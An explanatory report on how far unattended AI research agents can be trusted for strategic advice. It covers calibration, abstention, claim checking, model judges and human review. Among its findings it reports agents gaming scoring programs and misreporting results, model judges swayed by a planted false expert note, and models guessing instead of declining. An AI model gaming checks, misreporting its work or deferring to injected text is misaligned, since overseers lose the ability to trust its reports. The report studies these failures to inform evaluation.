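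In the Nigerian case, an agent mistook a bargaining threat for a commitment. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake when it read preparations for war as bargaining. A general instruction to discount threats would therefore correct the first error but make the second worse.

The models did worst on 3 March, after nine countries had become involved. They all gave high probabilities to further expansion, and their average score on that day's three questions about a wider war was 0.55, barely better than answering 50 percent. They had also been too optimistic before the strikes, when all of them expected a fairly quick diplomatic solution. By 6 March they typically expected a fragile pause in four to eight weeks and a lasting settlement only after months or years. The researchers couldn't score these later estimates because the war was still going on when they finished.

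The study's time limits may not have kept all later news from the models. Claude's analysis for 28 February discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's supreme leader, which the researchers' timeline dates to 3 March.

### Why advice is harder to score than a forecast

A manufacturer can check a forecast of export restrictions after a year by comparing it with what happened. To check the advice to buy a stockpile, it would have to compare the results of buying and not buying, but it sees only one of them.

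In this simple case the manufacturer can work out roughly what would have happened otherwise, because one company's stockpile doesn't affect what the ministry does. It can't do this when the advice is meant to change events. Suppose the agent recommends lobbying the ministry, and no restrictions follow. Nobody can tell whether the lobbying prevented them, because nobody can observe the same year without it.

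Results are also a noisy guide to the quality of advice, and the results of only three or four recommendations mostly reflect luck. At a 35 percent chance of restrictions, a company without a stockpile loses $1.4 million on average, or $0.4 million more than the stockpile costs. But each such company loses either $4 million or nothing, so about 90 of them, with independent risks, would have to go without a stockpile before the $0.4 million difference reached twice its standard error.

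The right answer also depends on what the client values. The 25 percent threshold applies only if a $4 million loss is four times as bad as a $1 million expense. If that loss would also breach the terms of a bank loan, the manufacturer might consider it as bad as losing $10 million, and the threshold would fall to 10 percent. At a 20 percent chance of restrictions, the agent should advise the manufacturer to buy and a richer competitor not to. An agent that doesn't know about the loan could wrongly advise the manufacturer not to buy, even if its forecast is perfect.

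*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a journal's special issue on AI and strategy, sorts strategic questions by the causal reasoning they require. For the manufacturer, its four levels might look like this:

| Level | General question | Mineral example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What will happen if things continue? | Will the country restrict exports? |
| Intervention | What happens if we take a familiar action? | How much production would a stockpile protect? |
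| Counterfactual | What would happen if we did something new to us? | Would a joint processing plant work here, as it has in other industries? |
| New model | What would make a different future possible? | Could we redesign the product to do without the mineral? |

Past data helps most with the questions at the top and least with those at the bottom. The essay predicts that companies will delegate strategy to AI where they can measure its performance, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. A client may then get well-tested forecasts about the stockpile while nobody examines the redesign, even if the redesign would save far more money.

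### Accurate forecasts, untried options

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models this danger mathematically. Companies in a market let AI agents choose their business models, and each agent learns only from the results of the options it has chosen. The agents eventually predict those results almost perfectly, and they choose the options they estimate to be best. But they can leave better options untried because they misjudged them early on.

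An agent with a flawless forecasting record can still give consistently bad advice. Suppose the manufacturer's agent recommends the $1 million stockpile every year because it believes a second supplier abroad would cost $1.3 million. If the supplier would provide the same protection for $0.6 million, the manufacturer loses $0.4 million a year. The agent forecasts the stockpile's cost correctly every time, but nothing ever corrects its estimate of the supplier's cost.

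A manager could escape by adding an option the agent hadn't considered, but has little reason to do so while profits are high. The result follows from the model's assumptions and doesn't show how often real companies get stuck. In practice, the manufacturer could place a small trial order with the other supplier.

### When other people respond

Advice also has to allow for how others will react. In *AI as Strategist*, a book chapter listed by the research institute RAND, Mazarr (2026) gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini strategy scenarios, had them respond to one another's moves and then discussed the lessons with them. Even models that identified the risk of escalation could still escalate towards conflict as they responded to one another. Mazarr calls this "admittedly anecdotal evidence" because he used only a few scenarios and models.

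Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) describes a similar pattern in separate simulated crises. The models could reason about their opponents' thinking but often escalated. In many of the scenarios, a regime faced the threat of a first strike or annihilation, so the results are a poor guide to how an agent would advise a company in a dispute with a ministry.

People inside the company respond to advice too. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, a working paper with the same title as Mazarr's chapter, models a strategist who announces some choices so that managers can fit their own decisions to them. Each decision k earns

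Rₖ = αₖ (if the choice suits outside conditions) + Σ γₖₗ (for every other decision l that it fits)

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing and product design departments each have a decision to make. Each decision earns $1 million if it suits the market and another $2 million if it fits the other department's decision. The departments earn $4 million if they both follow an agent's plan that is consistent but wrong about the market, and only $2 million if each makes the right choice for the market but the two choices clash. A good result therefore doesn't show that the agent's analysis was correct, because the benefit may have come from coordination.

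Gans concludes that an AI strategist needs less formal authority where data is plentiful, because managers will tend to agree with it anyway. Authority matters more where managers disagree with the AI. But these conclusions follow from an assumption that AI is better than people in data-rich settings and worse in new or ambiguous ones. The paper does not measure how good AI strategists are.

### Trials that measured results

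Randomised experiments compare companies that received the advice with a similar group that didn't. The second group gives a good estimate of what would have happened to the first without the advice, which no one can observe directly in a single company.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports such an experiment in Kenya. The researchers gave randomly chosen small business owners access to an adviser that ran on GPT-4, then measured their revenues and profits. On average, they detected no effect. The adviser made businesses that were doing badly at the start perform nearly 10 percent worse, but it may have improved the performance of those that were doing well by more than 15 percent.

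The two groups of owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the weaker owners followed generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgement to filter them out.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and a chat about a small shop differs greatly from an unattended report on export policy. Newer agents may give fewer bad suggestions. But the experiment shows that the value of advice can depend on who receives it, so an agent's average result may not apply to a particular client. It also suggests a risk in letting an agent carry out its own recommendations, because the stronger owners seem to have benefited from not following some of the advice they received.

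Other recent trials don't yet provide the missing evidence. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 startups that tested the effect of information about AI rather than advice from it. Startups that learned how other companies had reorganised around AI found 44 percent more uses for it. Cirera (2026), in *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, registered a trial with 600 businesses that will measure sales and profits, with a final survey in 2027.

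## Does an agent know when it is likely to be wrong?

If an agent could flag its own weak conclusions, a person would need to check only those. An agent can be aware of its limits in three ways, and it may manage one without the others:

- Calibration on world events, such as new export restrictions.
- Confidence in its own work. The agent should be able to tell whether it has probably misread the decree.
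- Abstention. If the agent can't find out whether the licences cover refined metal, it should report that instead of guessing.

Forecasting contests measure only the first. An agent with a good forecasting record may still misread a decree and give no warning.

### Confidence in finished work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether agents can predict their own success. They used 100 programming tasks, because software tests show whether a solution works. Three models attempted the tasks, and another agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success at several points:

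- Before the work, the estimating agent saw the task and the existing code but couldn't run or change anything.
- During the work, it saw the progress so far, after a quarter, half and three-quarters of the steps.
- After the work, it saw the finished solution and judged whether it was correct.
- In a second version of the final review, its instructions were to look for bugs before giving a probability.

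The table shows the average estimates. It also shows discrimination, which here means the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
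| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Discrimination before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average estimate in the table is far too high. Gemini solved 22 percent of the tasks but, after looking at its finished work, predicted a success rate of 77 percent. All nine sets of estimates had worse Brier scores than answering 50 percent every time would have. The models' predictions were also unreliable when they agreed. Before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome for 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

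The estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary review did, even though the agent had less information. The advantage appeared in all three models, but in each it was small enough to be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. When asked to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent first estimated a 45 percent chance of success, because the solution depended on the exact name of an internal setting that it couldn't look up. The reviewer saw code that looked sensible and estimated 82 percent, but the code failed.

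Claude's confidence usually fell during the work, with its average estimated chance of success dropping from 58 percent to 17 percent. The estimate fell slightly more on tasks Claude went on to solve than on those it failed, so the drop was not a useful warning of failure.

Looking for bugs made the final review less overconfident, perhaps because it counteracts confirmation bias. In one case, a one-line fix that added a missing field to a library catalogue failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85 percent chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would drop the field again and gave the fix only a 25 percent chance. Across all the models, the share of failed attempts given at least a 70 percent chance of working fell from 72 to 45 percent.

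Kaddour and colleagues conclude that this method gave the best calibration. That is true among estimates made before or after the work, but some estimates made during the work had a smaller calibration error. For example, GPT's error was 0.19 at the three-quarter mark, compared with 0.30 after looking for bugs.

GPT's search for bugs also did not help distinguish wrong solutions from right ones. It lowered confidence by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, about the same as subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, as a client would want, but the difference could be due to chance.

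Even the best discrimination in the table, 0.64, would save a human reviewer little work. Suppose 30 of a report's 100 conclusions are wrong, and the manufacturer has time to check 30. Checking 30 at random would find about 9 of the errors. Checking the 30 with the lowest confidence would find about 13 if discrimination were 0.64, and about 22 if it were 0.90. These last two estimates assume that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong conclusions.

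Newer models may judge their work better, and the study covered only programming. A strategic analysis has no test suite, so an agent reviewing its own explanation of a ministry's motives has even less evidence than an agent judging code by how plausible it looks.

### Guessing instead of declining

The company Artificial Analysis measures abstention with a test called AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions about subjects such as business, law and health. It reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

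wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

In autumn 2026, leading models differed widely in how often they guessed when they could not answer a question correctly. Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4 percent of such questions and Gemini 4 Carbon on 11 percent, while GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 55 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra on 59 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in early November, at 68 percent, but its other published scores imply that it guessed on roughly 70 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly.

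A rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of a model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives both accuracy and hallucination rates for two models in September, from which one can work out what happens on 1,000 questions:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 630 | 500 |
| Wrong | 189 | 75 |
| Declined or partly answered | 181 | 425 |
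| Hallucination rate | 51% | 15% |
| Wrong share of full answers | 23% | 13% |

Argon gave fewer wrong answers but also 130 fewer correct ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the two models are about equally useful. If the harm is three times the good, Argon is much better. A manufacturer about to spend a million dollars based on one fact about a decree is closer to the second case.

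The September figures come from an older set of questions. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, and added new ones. Argon's fall from 15 to 4 percent therefore doesn't show that the model improved, and the 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra can't be compared with the 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI cut the rate of guessing on the older questions from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy on them rose by four points. So a developer can reduce guessing without reducing accuracy.

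Clients should also check what a vendor means by "hallucination rate." Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post first listed a rate of 4.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, then 2 percent about three hours later. OpenAI was evidently measuring something different from what Artificial Analysis measures.

Models guess partly because most tests reward it. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out when it launched AA-Omniscience that grading without a penalty for wrong answers gives models and their developers a reason to attempt every question. A model that is 20 percent sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. If the test deducts one point for a wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 percent sure.

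AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall. A research agent can also look things up, so it will face fewer questions that it can't answer, but it usually still won't be able to answer questions about a ministry's unpublished plans. The test doesn't measure whether an agent reports that it has searched and found nothing.

### A confidence value for each claim

An agent could attach a confidence value to each claim, so that the reader knows which sentences to check first. Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, describe an agent that does this:

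1. A planner divides the topic into sections, and the system writes narrower questions for each one.
2. A search model works on each question in repeated rounds of thinking, searching and reading.
3. The search model updates a confidence score as it goes. The score comes from a part of the model that developers trained together with the rest, to improve both the answers and the confidence.
4. The finished report shows a score after each claim. The researchers treat scores above 6 as high and those below 4 as low.

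For the mineral report, "exporters have needed licences since March" might get an 8 and "the government wants processing plants" a 3.

The score is meant to reflect how well the evidence supports a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true. If five newspapers print a minister's bluff, the claim may get a high score. A claim in a one-sided report could also score high because the agent never saw the opposing evidence.

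The printed example also raises doubts about whether the score tracks the evidence. The agent was researching the investor Duan Yongping. Its first search returned a one-sentence summary of his three principles, and its confidence was 3. It then opened the page, received the same sentence, and raised its confidence to 8. Yuan and colleagues write that claims with quantitative evidence get higher scores, but in the finished report a precise figure for Coca-Cola's share of Warren Buffett's portfolio got only 3.

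The calibration test used questions with known answers, not the claims in the reports. The model's calibration error was 0.34, where zero is perfect, slightly better than 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o. On the ordinary measure of calibration error, 0.34 would mean that stated confidence is off by 34 percentage points on average.

Testing the claims would be much harder, because some of them, such as a claim about the government's motive, may never have a reference answer. Developers can calibrate an agent on claims that people can check and assume that its confidence scores are equally accurate for other claims, but this is risky. Experts confirmed about 85 percent of Kosmos's data-analysis statements but only 58 percent of its synthesis statements. If Kosmos had been calibrated on the first group to give claims that seemed sound a score of 85 percent, that score would have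 been about 27 points too high for synthesis statements.

Expert judgement can replace a reference answer, as it did for Kosmos. But experts may disagree about a ministry's motives, and the developer would need them to judge many claims at each level of confidence.

### Do research and longer reasoning help?

More research usually makes forecasts more accurate, but can also make an agent confident for bad reasons. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) had ten models forecast 150 events traded on Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. Each model forecast each event at five points in the life of its market, with and without web search, and never saw the market price. Search improved the overall Brier score of all ten models, but made the score worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point.

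Politics was the weak area, where seven of the ten models did worse with search than without it. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market's Brier score without search, but with search its score was 48 percent worse than the market's. There were only 30 political markets, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The scores also don't show whether calibration or discrimination got worse.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) measured calibration separately. It tested four models from 2025 on forecasting questions, with and without up to ten news excerpts. The news improved the calibration of all four models on finance and worsened it for all four on geopolitics. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June. Without news, one model answered no with a confidence of 0.85. After reading headlines that such tariffs were "likely",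 it switched to yes with a confidence of 0.65, which was wrong. An agent that reads speculation about an export ban could make the same mistake.

These figures are weak evidence because each category had only 25 questions, and some of the figures must be wrong. Without news, GPT-4.1 picked the right outcome on 22 of the 25 geopolitical questions, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If its probabilities had matched its answers, its score could not have been worse than 0.34. Karkar and Chopra may sometimes have scored the model's confidence in "no" as its probability of "yes", which would distort the calibration figures too.

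There is less evidence on longer reasoning. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which deeper reasoning harmed calibration, but they didn't test this. They found that Claude Opus 4.5 beat the market when it made four to seven searches and lost to it when it made 13 or more, but harder questions may have prompted more searches. In the programming study, longer runs had no consistent effect on discrimination. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through a run, it rose from 0.49 to 0.64 for Gemini, fell from 0.62 to 0.52 for Claude and stayed at 0.53 for GPT. These results don't give a client reason to trust an agent's stated confidence more after a long run.

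### The cost of a wrong 90 percent

Miscalibration costs the client money when it changes a decision. Suppose a mineral's price has jumped, and stockpiling it would cost a manufacturer an extra $3.2 million. Without a stockpile, restrictions on the mineral would cost the manufacturer $4 million, so buying pays off on average only if the chance of restrictions is above 80 percent. The agent puts that chance at 90 percent, but events it rates at 90 percent happen only 70 percent of the time. A manufacturer that relied on the agent's estimate would therefore buy the stockpile when waiting would be cheaper on average.

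| | If 90% means 90% | If 90% means 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss avoided | $3.6 million | $2.8 million |
| Cost of the stockpile | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Average result of buying | gain of $0.4 million | loss of $0.4 million |

The manufacturer expects to gain $0.4 million but loses $0.4 million on average. The agent has called something "very likely" that is only "likely" as Directive 203 defines those terms. At the stockpile's old price of $1 million, the same error would have cost nothing, because buying was worthwhile at any probability above 25 percent.

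If the manufacturer knew that the agent's 90 percent forecasts had come true only 70 percent of the time, it could treat "90 percent" as 70 percent and decide not to buy. The manufacturer would need about 20 forecasts at 90 percent with known outcomes before that 20-point gap reached twice its standard error. An agent that rarely gives such a high probability could take years to produce that many.

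Even a perfect correction of the average would miss some profitable purchases. Suppose that in half the cases where the agent gives 90 percent, the evidence is sound and the true chance is 95 percent, while in the other half the agent has relied on a rumour and the true chance is 45 percent. The average is still 70 percent, so a manufacturer that can't tell the cases apart should never buy. If it could tell them apart, it would buy only in the first half and gain $0.6 million each time on average, or $0.3 million per forecast. A check that reliably caught the rumours would be worth up to that much, far more than a day of an expert's time costs.

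## What checks can replace a human reviewer?

When no person reads along, software or a second model has to look for the errors. The available checks differ in what they can settle:

| Check | What it can settle | Mineral example | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the code again | Whether the code and data produce the stated number | The country's 62 percent share of ore production | The wrong data, or a method that answers a different question |
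| Fetch the cited page | Whether the page exists and contains the quoted words | The date on the decree | A genuine quotation that doesn't support the sentence, or a false page |
| Have a second model judge a claim | Whether the evidence it can find probably supports the claim | The licences cover refined metal | Errors that both models make, and claims that no source settles |
| Have a second model judge the argument | Whether the reasoning looks sound | The government wants processing plants, so a ban is likely | A fluent argument with a hidden flaw |

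Checks that run code or fetch pages take little judgement. A model's review of another model's work is an opinion, but it is the only automatic check for most explanations, forecasts and recommendations.

Ding and colleagues rank checks in a similar order, from formal proof at the top to human judgement and model opinion near the bottom. Their survey describes a "verification gap" between what research agents produce and what anyone else can check. Of 24 working systems, 83 percent released their code, but only 38 percent released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to repeat a run. Nine systems fed their own results back into further research without human involvement, and only one of them, which predates language models, had an outside check on those results. The survey covers mostly computational research, and a second coder agreed less with its autonomy ratings than with its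 counts of released files.

Released code may not be enough either. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to audit 188 collections of code and reports from research agents but could not check 92 of them, mostly because a dataset or trained model was missing. A buyer of strategic analysis should therefore ask in advance for the agent's code, data, saved pages and notes.

### Running the code and tracing the numbers

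Google's Chain-of-Evidence audit shows how far these checks can go. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, start from the principle that every claim must lead through a recorded chain to its source. In a later summary, Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, add that the chain must also support the claim. The audit makes four checks on a paper written by an agent:

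1. Software runs the submitted code again and compares the result with the score in the paper.
2. Several model judges vote on whether the code breaks the rules of the task, for example by exploiting the scoring program.
3. Software looks up every reference in scholarly databases, and a model examines the near-misses.
4. Model judges vote on whether the paper describes the method that the code uses.

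The researchers audited 15 papers from each of five systems, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers that broke the rules | Invented references | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
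| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

Google designed ScientistOne to pass these checks, so its lead is unsurprising. AI Scientist v2 did poorly largely because its design doesn't suit these tasks. But the audit found errors that a reader of the papers could hardly have noticed. For example, one paper by AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 25.39 from a side experiment, while the code it submitted scored 22.79.

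The judges' votes were less dependable. One DeepScientist program exploited the scoring method by rearranging its data, but only two of five judges objected, so the table doesn't count it as a violation. People reviewed the violations the judges had flagged, but that review can't show how many others the judges missed.

ScientistOne also checks its own claims before it finishes a paper, but the check missed a description of a fixed routing procedure as a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" and some exaggerated wording, such as "near-optimal". A strategic report contains many more descriptive claims like these than measured scores.

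Tracing a number to its source can also miss an error that is already in the source. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested a check that compared each report with its results file and run log. The check flagged all 49 cases in which they disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same false result. If the agent counts the wrong ore and copies 62 percent into all three, this check will pass it. A model from a different company flagged 23 of those 25 cases and correctly identified the fault in 21.

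Code can also do part of the interpretation. *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes agents that test medical hypotheses on scans, with a fixed formula that labels each result. A hypothesis counts as refuted only if the data show a significant effect in the opposite direction, or show no significant effect in a study large enough to have had an 80 percent chance of detecting one. If the study was too small, the label is "underpowered". Such a rule would probably give that label to the mineral report's claim that the country tightens export rules in election years, which rests on four elections. The agent still chooses the data and the test.

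### A model that checks claims

A checker has to search beyond the report to find out whether a claim is true, and not just whether its cited page supports it. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) began *DeepFact* by measuring how well people do this. They recruited PhD-level specialists and had agents write reports on questions the specialists had proposed in their own fields. The specialists then labelled important and risky claims from the reports as supported, inconclusive or contradicted.

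A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by planting a realistic error in a sentence from a report, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8 percent right. About four in five of the tests were unsupported claims, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored about 80 percent if any rejection counted as correct. The specialists must therefore have accepted many unsupported claims. But the tests were deliberately difficult, so the specialists were probably more accurate on ordinary claims.

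Huang and colleagues concluded that expert labels shouldn't be final. Their procedure, Audit-then-Score, allows for revision:

1. Experts label the claims and give their reasons.
2. A verifier, here an agent that researches each claim, gives its own labels. Where it disagrees with the experts, it has to submit evidence.
3. An auditor compares the two sets of reasons and changes the label only if the verifier's case is stronger.
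4. The researchers score the verifier against the revised labels.

The same experts acted as auditors for three rounds, each with a stronger verifier. Their accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 80.4, 85.3 and then 90.9 percent. The first verifier was right on about 73 percent of the tests, so expert and verifier together did better than either alone. When the expert was right and the verifier wrong, the expert kept the right answer about five times in six. When both were wrong, the error always remained. Some of the improvement may simply come from the experts looking at the same claims again.

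The researchers' own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, asks follow-up questions about each one and repeats this until it has enough evidence. It was 83.4 percent accurate when run on GPT-4.1 and 87.2 percent on GPT-5, compared with 58.5 percent for the best traditional fact-checker. The GPT-4.1 results imply that it accepted between a fifth and a quarter of the unsupported claims. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because two of the three audit rounds revised the labels in response to its objections.

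Checking the mineral report's 120 cited sentences would cost about $140, at $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers the price to 21 cents per claim, but also lowers accuracy to 76.3 percent. The verifier can only compare a claim with what others have published, so it can't confirm the ministry's real motive, which nobody has published.

### A model that judges the argument

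Model judges agree with people less as the question gets broader. When Zhu and colleagues asked their judge about one specific false conclusion, agreement was almost perfect. Agreement was only moderate on whether a source supports a claim, and weak on which of two reports had better evidence.

A model judge can miss a bad argument if it is well written. *DREAM* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted circular arguments and unsupported claims in reports but kept the prose fluent. A common quality score fell by only about 9 percent on average, and was often higher for the flawed report. Scores from a method that specifically tested the reasoning fell by about 40 percent. A judge should therefore be given specific questions about the reasoning, such as whether the evidence also fits a rival explanation. Flaws that an agent makes on its own may be harder to detect than planted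 ones.

A judge may also reach the right verdict and then abandon it. *Grounded but Not Immune* tested four models as judges of other agents' work, giving them tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers compared each judge's verdicts with and without a false sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and found that it failed or succeeded. This sentence overturned up to 40 percent of the correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it overturned 18 percent across all five sets of tasks. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly, but still marked the work as a failure.

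The judges went wrong in three ways:

- Over-trust: the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. This explained 67 percent of the overturned verdicts for one Claude model and 75 percent for the other.
- Hallucination: the judge invented evidence or an extra requirement to justify the change.
- Under-investigation: the judge stopped at the first sign that the note was right.

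Asking the judge to investigate longer would not solve this, since the Claude judges changed their verdicts more often in runs where they did. A warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable helped by cutting the share of correct verdicts that Sonnet overturned from 18 to 5 percent, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note happened to correct from 30 to 12 percent.

The note in this experiment was unusually blunt, but an unattended system can easily produce a similar one. A sub-agent might write "confirmed by a trade lawyer" beside its reading of the decree and pass both to the checker. The checker should probably receive the claim and the original documents without the first agent's comments or stated confidence.

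### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss it 20 percent of the time, and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, the result depends on φ, the correlation between their misses:

share missed by both = 0.2² + φ × 0.2 × 0.8

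Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among the errors of nine models from seven families. At that correlation, about 10 percent of errors would get past two checkers that each miss 20 percent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which gives about 7 percent. A second model would therefore catch half to two-thirds of the errors that the first one missed, not the four-fifths it would catch if their errors were independent.

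Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth with the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

This comes to 2.2 for the nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, and their unanimous answers were right 90.9 percent of the time. The questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, which people often dispute, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

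Models also make the same errors on questions with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on another set of questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, so more accurate models may not be better at catching each other's errors.

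Adding a different kind of check helps more than adding another model. In Dong's test on 140 faulty data items, a set of fixed rules missed 34 percent and a model missed 54 percent. Together they missed 20 percent, close to the 18 percent expected if their misses were independent. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) similarly reports that a panel of seven model judges became more accurate when a separate verification signal replaced one of them, although the signal strongly affected only about 16 percent of the items.

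Extra checks also raise false alarms. In Dong's test on general computer code, one reading by the model caught 10.7 percent of the faulty programs. Eight readings caught 30.0 percent but also flagged 16.0 percent of the correct programs. If a person has to check every alarm, the client may still have to pay for human review.

### People approve fluent errors too

Human review also has weaknesses. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 70 percent of the answers were correct. One group saw the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third an AI-written explanation of the answer.

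| What the reviewer saw | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column is calculated from the published averages for acceptance and accuracy. People with an AI explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article, yet they were just as confident. The problem was worse for answers that summarised or combined information, which most resemble strategic conclusions. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so a more critical explanation might do less harm. Also, the reviewers were members of the public with little at stake.

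Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. A client who has received several good reports from the same agent has a similar reason to trust the next one.

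People also defer more when an answer is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. A signature at the end of a long report is therefore weak evidence that anyone found its errors. The reviewer needs the original passages, enough time and a short list of claims to check.

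### Auditing a report by sampling

A buyer can estimate a report's error rate without checking every claim. Suppose 5 percent of the claims in a large collection of reports are wrong. The chance that 60 randomly chosen claims contain no error is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

If the buyer checks 60 claims and finds no errors, it can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 5 percent. If it finds one error, that limit rises to just under 8 percent. A computer should pick the claims at random, because a person may choose those that are easy to look up.

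These limits assume that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who misses 26 percent of errors, as the people with the full article did, can only conclude that the rate is below about 7 percent. For a reviewer who misses 60 percent, the limit is 12 percent.

Sampling also takes time. Building the DeepFact benchmark took more than 400 expert hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim including repeat audits. At that pace, checking 60 claims would take 25 hours. The buyer could reduce the time per report by drawing one sample from all the reports a vendor delivered in a year.

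A particular conclusion can be unreliable even when a report's error rate is low. The mineral report has 120 cited sentences. If the manufacturer checks 60 of them at random and finds no errors, it can be 95 percent confident that the whole report contains at most four errors. But the forecast of new restrictions rests on only four sentences, which cover the licensing rule, the two earlier export cuts, the promise of processing plants and the election. Each has a 50 percent chance of being checked, and the chance that all four are checked is only 6 percent.

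The manufacturer should therefore check those four in full, which would take less than two hours at the same pace. It can find such claims by asking, for each claim in the argument, whether the advice would change if the claim were false. If the forecast would fall from 35 to 20 percent without the two earlier export cuts, the decision to buy the stockpile depends on whether those cuts happened. An error in the name of the mining minister probably wouldn't change the advice. Checking a random sample of the remaining sentences then shows how careful the agent was in general.

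Neither check reveals evidence that the agent left out, because a missing decree is not among the report's claims. The reviewer has to search for omitted evidence separately, starting with the strongest rival explanation.

### Where to put a single human checkpoint

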